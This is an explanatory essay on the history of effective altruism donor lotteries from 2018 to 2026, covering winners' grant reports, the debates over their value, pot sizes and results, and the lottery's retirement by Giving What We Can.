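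A single forum post probably doesn't improve a whole movement's giving by 1%. Sempere later estimated that Gleave's write-up was worth about a tenth as much as his grants, or a little less. In this example, that would be up to $10,000, which still exceeds the $1,000 loss. In rk's model, reports were worthwhile even if they had no effect on other donors, because a winner who chooses slightly better with the whole pot can make up for a few lost entrants.

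Denise Melchin, one of the prize judges, raised the harder problem that readers may trust lottery winners too much. People tend to trust the reasoning of large donors, usually with good reason, because most have had practice. But a lottery winner has no more expertise than any other donor making a first large gift. Misplaced trust in a winner's report could make readers' giving worse, and a large donor pool would multiply this harm just as it would the benefit. In the example, if giving became 1% worse instead of 1% better, the result would be a $300,000 loss instead of a gain.

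After Melchin's objection, rk was unsure whether reports were good or bad, but thought that readers would discount a winner's views at least a little and that it was useful to hear from someone whose mistakes differed from those of the major funders. Another participant pointed out that winners seemed to investigate more deeply, and get better access to organisations, than they would have as small donors. Gleave also set out his starting points and search, which gives readers some protection because they can see how far his conclusions depend on them.

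The model left out the lottery's growth, and rk acknowledged that if reports slowed that growth, the effect could outweigh everything else. There is a little evidence that the prospect of writing a report did put people off. Two years later, a commenter on another winner's report said they had heard people say they were hesitant to enter because they didn't want to be obliged to publish.

### Do reports make winners too cautious?

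Another commenter on rk's post guessed that reports in Gleave's style did net harm, for a different reason. Institutional funders already favour large grants to established people, while a lottery winner can back something new, small or risky, or act on knowledge that is hard to share. The commenter thought such grants could do 2 to 10 times as much good, but that a winner who expects to defend every choice in public may avoid them. The commenter admired Gleave's work but worried that his approach would become the expected standard, and would have been happy with a short report that openly appealed to intuition and private information.

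In reply, a second commenter sorted grants into those a winner could justify publicly, those a winner could justify only privately, and those nobody could justify. Pressure to publish would discourage the last two kinds. If privately justifiable grants do twice as much good as publicly justifiable ones, and unjustifiable grants do none, reports break even when half the grants they prevent are unjustifiable. If privately justifiable grants do ten times as much good, reports break even only when nine in ten are unjustifiable. The second commenter suspected that some unjustifiable grants would do active harm, through well-funded and visible blunders, and that the typical entrant had no useful private information.

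The first commenter answered that the advantage came more from trust than from secrets. The commenter said that everyone knows some capable people whom the big funders don't know, and that a typical winner would probably have one or two such opportunities.

Gleave's largest grant, to ALLFED, doesn't clearly support either side. ALLFED was tiny and worked on a subject that almost nobody else studied, so the prospect of publishing did not push him towards a safe, established charity. But its published papers and numerical estimates made it unusually easy to defend in public for an organisation of its size.

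### What two other winners published

Telleen-Lawton's second grant from the 2017 pot is a much better example of what the first commenter had in mind. In April 2020 he heard through a colleague and friend about Epidemic Forecasting, a new project to help governments respond to the pandemic. He already trusted the people behind it and thought that even a week's delay could matter, so he quickly committed the remaining $23,500 and added some of his own money. He thought the project would probably come to nothing but considered it an excellent gamble.

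He explained all this publicly in August 2020, after the decision. He wrote a shorter account than Gleave's, with more about what went wrong. He estimated that careless investment of the unspent money had cost the pot at least $5,000, and thought his biggest mistake was probably not telling more people that he was looking for projects to fund. He said he would have spent a couple of hours choosing among organisations he already knew if he had been giving away only his original $5,000, but winning $46,000 led him to look for projects that would act differently because of his money. He credited his first grant with letting the Czech association hire its first employee at least eight months earlier than it otherwise could have.

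Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a trader in Hong Kong, won the $500,000 lottery drawn in January 2019. He had entered anonymously but decided to explain his grants. He modelled his approach partly on Gleave's report and regretted falling short of its standard. In December 2020 he announced his first two grants, totalling $165,000, to the European and Asia–Pacific branches of the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to farmed animal products.

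Rheingans-Yoo described Gleave's ALLFED grant as a model but did not follow it. His early attempts to find very young organisations to support were disappointing. He concluded that a donor like him could also look for what other donors had missed about an established charity, without repeating their whole evaluation. He thought donors who cared about animals overestimated how far moral arguments would persuade everyone else, and so undervalued an organisation trying to make alternatives to animal products cheaper and tastier. Being based in Hong Kong also helped him examine the organisation's Asian branch.

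These accounts give little reason to think that publishing reports makes winners give more cautiously. Telleen-Lawton published a report and still backed a risky project run by people he trusted. Rheingans-Yoo chose a charity that Animal Charity Evaluators had recommended for five years in a row, but he said this was because he had limited knowledge of younger groups.

### The lottery after 2018

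CEA, later through its EA Funds project, ran the lottery until the end of 2021, when Giving What We Can took over. Shulman replaced Christiano as the source of backing for the 2019–20 round. The pots grew to twenty times the size of Gleave's and then shrank again:

| Draw | Pots | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | $100,000 | Gleave won |
| January 2019 | $100,000; $500,000 | The guarantor won the smaller pot, Rheingans-Yoo the larger |
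| January 2020 | $100,000; $500,000 | Echo Nolan won the smaller pot, Elizabeth Barnes the larger |
| January 2021 | $20,000; $100,000; $500,000 | Patrick Brinich-Langlois won the largest |
| January 2022 | $100,000; $500,000; $2 million | Two entrants won $2.5 million between them |
| January 2023 | $100,000; $500,000; $2 million | The guarantor won all three |
| January 2024 | $100,000 | – |
| January 2025 | $200,000 | An anonymous entrant won |

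These 16 pots total $7.4 million. Without the four that the guarantor won in 2019 and 2023, the total is $4.7 million, which matches the winnings Giving What We Can reported in *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025).

Entrants did not fill the larger pots. *The 2022 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (Kuhn and Baka, 2022) later reported that the guarantor had a 74% chance of winning the $100,000 pot and a 96.6% chance of winning the $2 million pot, so entrants had put in about $26,000 and $68,000 respectively. For the next round, Giving What We Can offered a single $100,000 pot and said it would probably open bigger ones if it found more backers.

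A commenter called Jason worried that a winner in such a lottery would mostly direct the guarantor's money, which the guarantor might have spent better. Lorenzo Buonanno, who had won the $500,000 pot in January 2022, replied that the risk was equal for both sides. In the $2 million lottery, entrants had a 3.4% chance of directing the guarantor's $1,932,000, and the guarantor had a 96.6% chance of directing the entrants' $68,000. Each side could therefore expect to direct about $66,000 of the other's money. Since neither side gains on average, entering makes sense if a winner would use a large sum better than a small one.

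### The 2025 case against lotteries

In its December 2024 announcement, Giving What We Can still called lotteries one of the most effective ways for smaller donors to give. AnonymousEAForumAccount (2025), in *Donor Lotteries Aren't Worth the Effort*, replied that the lotteries' record gave little reason to believe this. Winners rarely publish what they learn or become professional grantmakers, so each new winner starts from scratch. Few people want to enter, and most of those who do are already committed effective altruists whose giving has less room to improve. The critic argued that EA Funds solves the same problem better because it pools gifts under managers chosen for their skill, while a lottery picks its evaluator by chance.

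Neel Nanda answered that lotteries are worthwhile even if the winner does no extra research, because they save the losers the effort of choosing where to give. A winner who thinks the professionals know better can give them the money.

The critic accepted that last point but doubted that winners would do so. The critic would be surprised if a random effective altruist could beat a fund manager after 40 hours of research, about as long as Gleave spent. Several months, or about 500 hours, might be enough, but the critic thought that only a huge improvement could justify spending so much time on a grant of $100,000 to $200,000. If the time is worth $50 an hour, 500 hours cost $25,000, so a $200,000 grant would have to do 12.5% more good than the same sum given to EA Funds. At $200 an hour, it would have to do 50% more good, which would be hard for a beginner to achieve.

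At least one winner seriously considered deferring. In *What would you do if you had half a million dollars* (2021), Brinich-Langlois doubted that he knew enough to outdo existing grantmakers. His options included three professionally run funds, investing the money for a few years, and paying someone to research the decision. Buonanno found that choosing between funds also required research. With $500,000 to give, he could reasonably ask knowledgeable people which funds were reliable, and he learned that one he might otherwise have supported probably wasn't. Neither example shows where the money finally went, so the critic's doubt about whether winners defer remains unresolved.

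The critic was right that the last published report on a winner's grants came from the 2018–19 lottery, as far as the forum's list of posts shows. Brinich-Langlois asked for advice before deciding, and Buonanno discussed the experience in a comment, but neither post is a report on grants. It looks as if Gleave inspired one successor and the custom of lottery reports then lapsed, although Sempere had credited him in 2021 with establishing it. The fear that his example would oblige every later winner to publish a report also proved unfounded.

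Larks replied that unpublished research still has value, because a winner who investigates more than the average entrant puts more thought behind each dollar. That is true, but it leaves out the benefit to other donors, which made up most of rk's estimate.

The figures on demand also support the critic. The final lottery attracted 21 donors, only three more than the first one eight years earlier, and they gave $108,577.65. The user calebp, apparently the Caleb who led EA Funds at the time, thought this mattered little because lotteries cost little to run and take up almost no attention from people who don't enter. His support carries some weight because EA Funds was the alternative the critic preferred. Low demand limits how much good lotteries can do, but it doesn't make them a bad choice for the few people who want one.

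### Is anyone still running one?

Giving What We Can announced in April 2025 that it was dropping the lottery and nine other projects to focus on its pledge, a public promise to donate. It said this did not necessarily mean the projects lacked value. It offered to hand over its software and had begun talks about a successor with CEA and EA Funds, which were preparing to merge, according to *EA Funds and CEA are merging*. A member of Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, said Manifund might be interested too.

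No successor appears to have started by December 2026. When someone asked about a 2025 lottery, Buonanno suggested that donors could organise their own, as Christiano and Shulman had done. They would need either a guarantor or, as in that first lottery, a pot no larger than the total entered.
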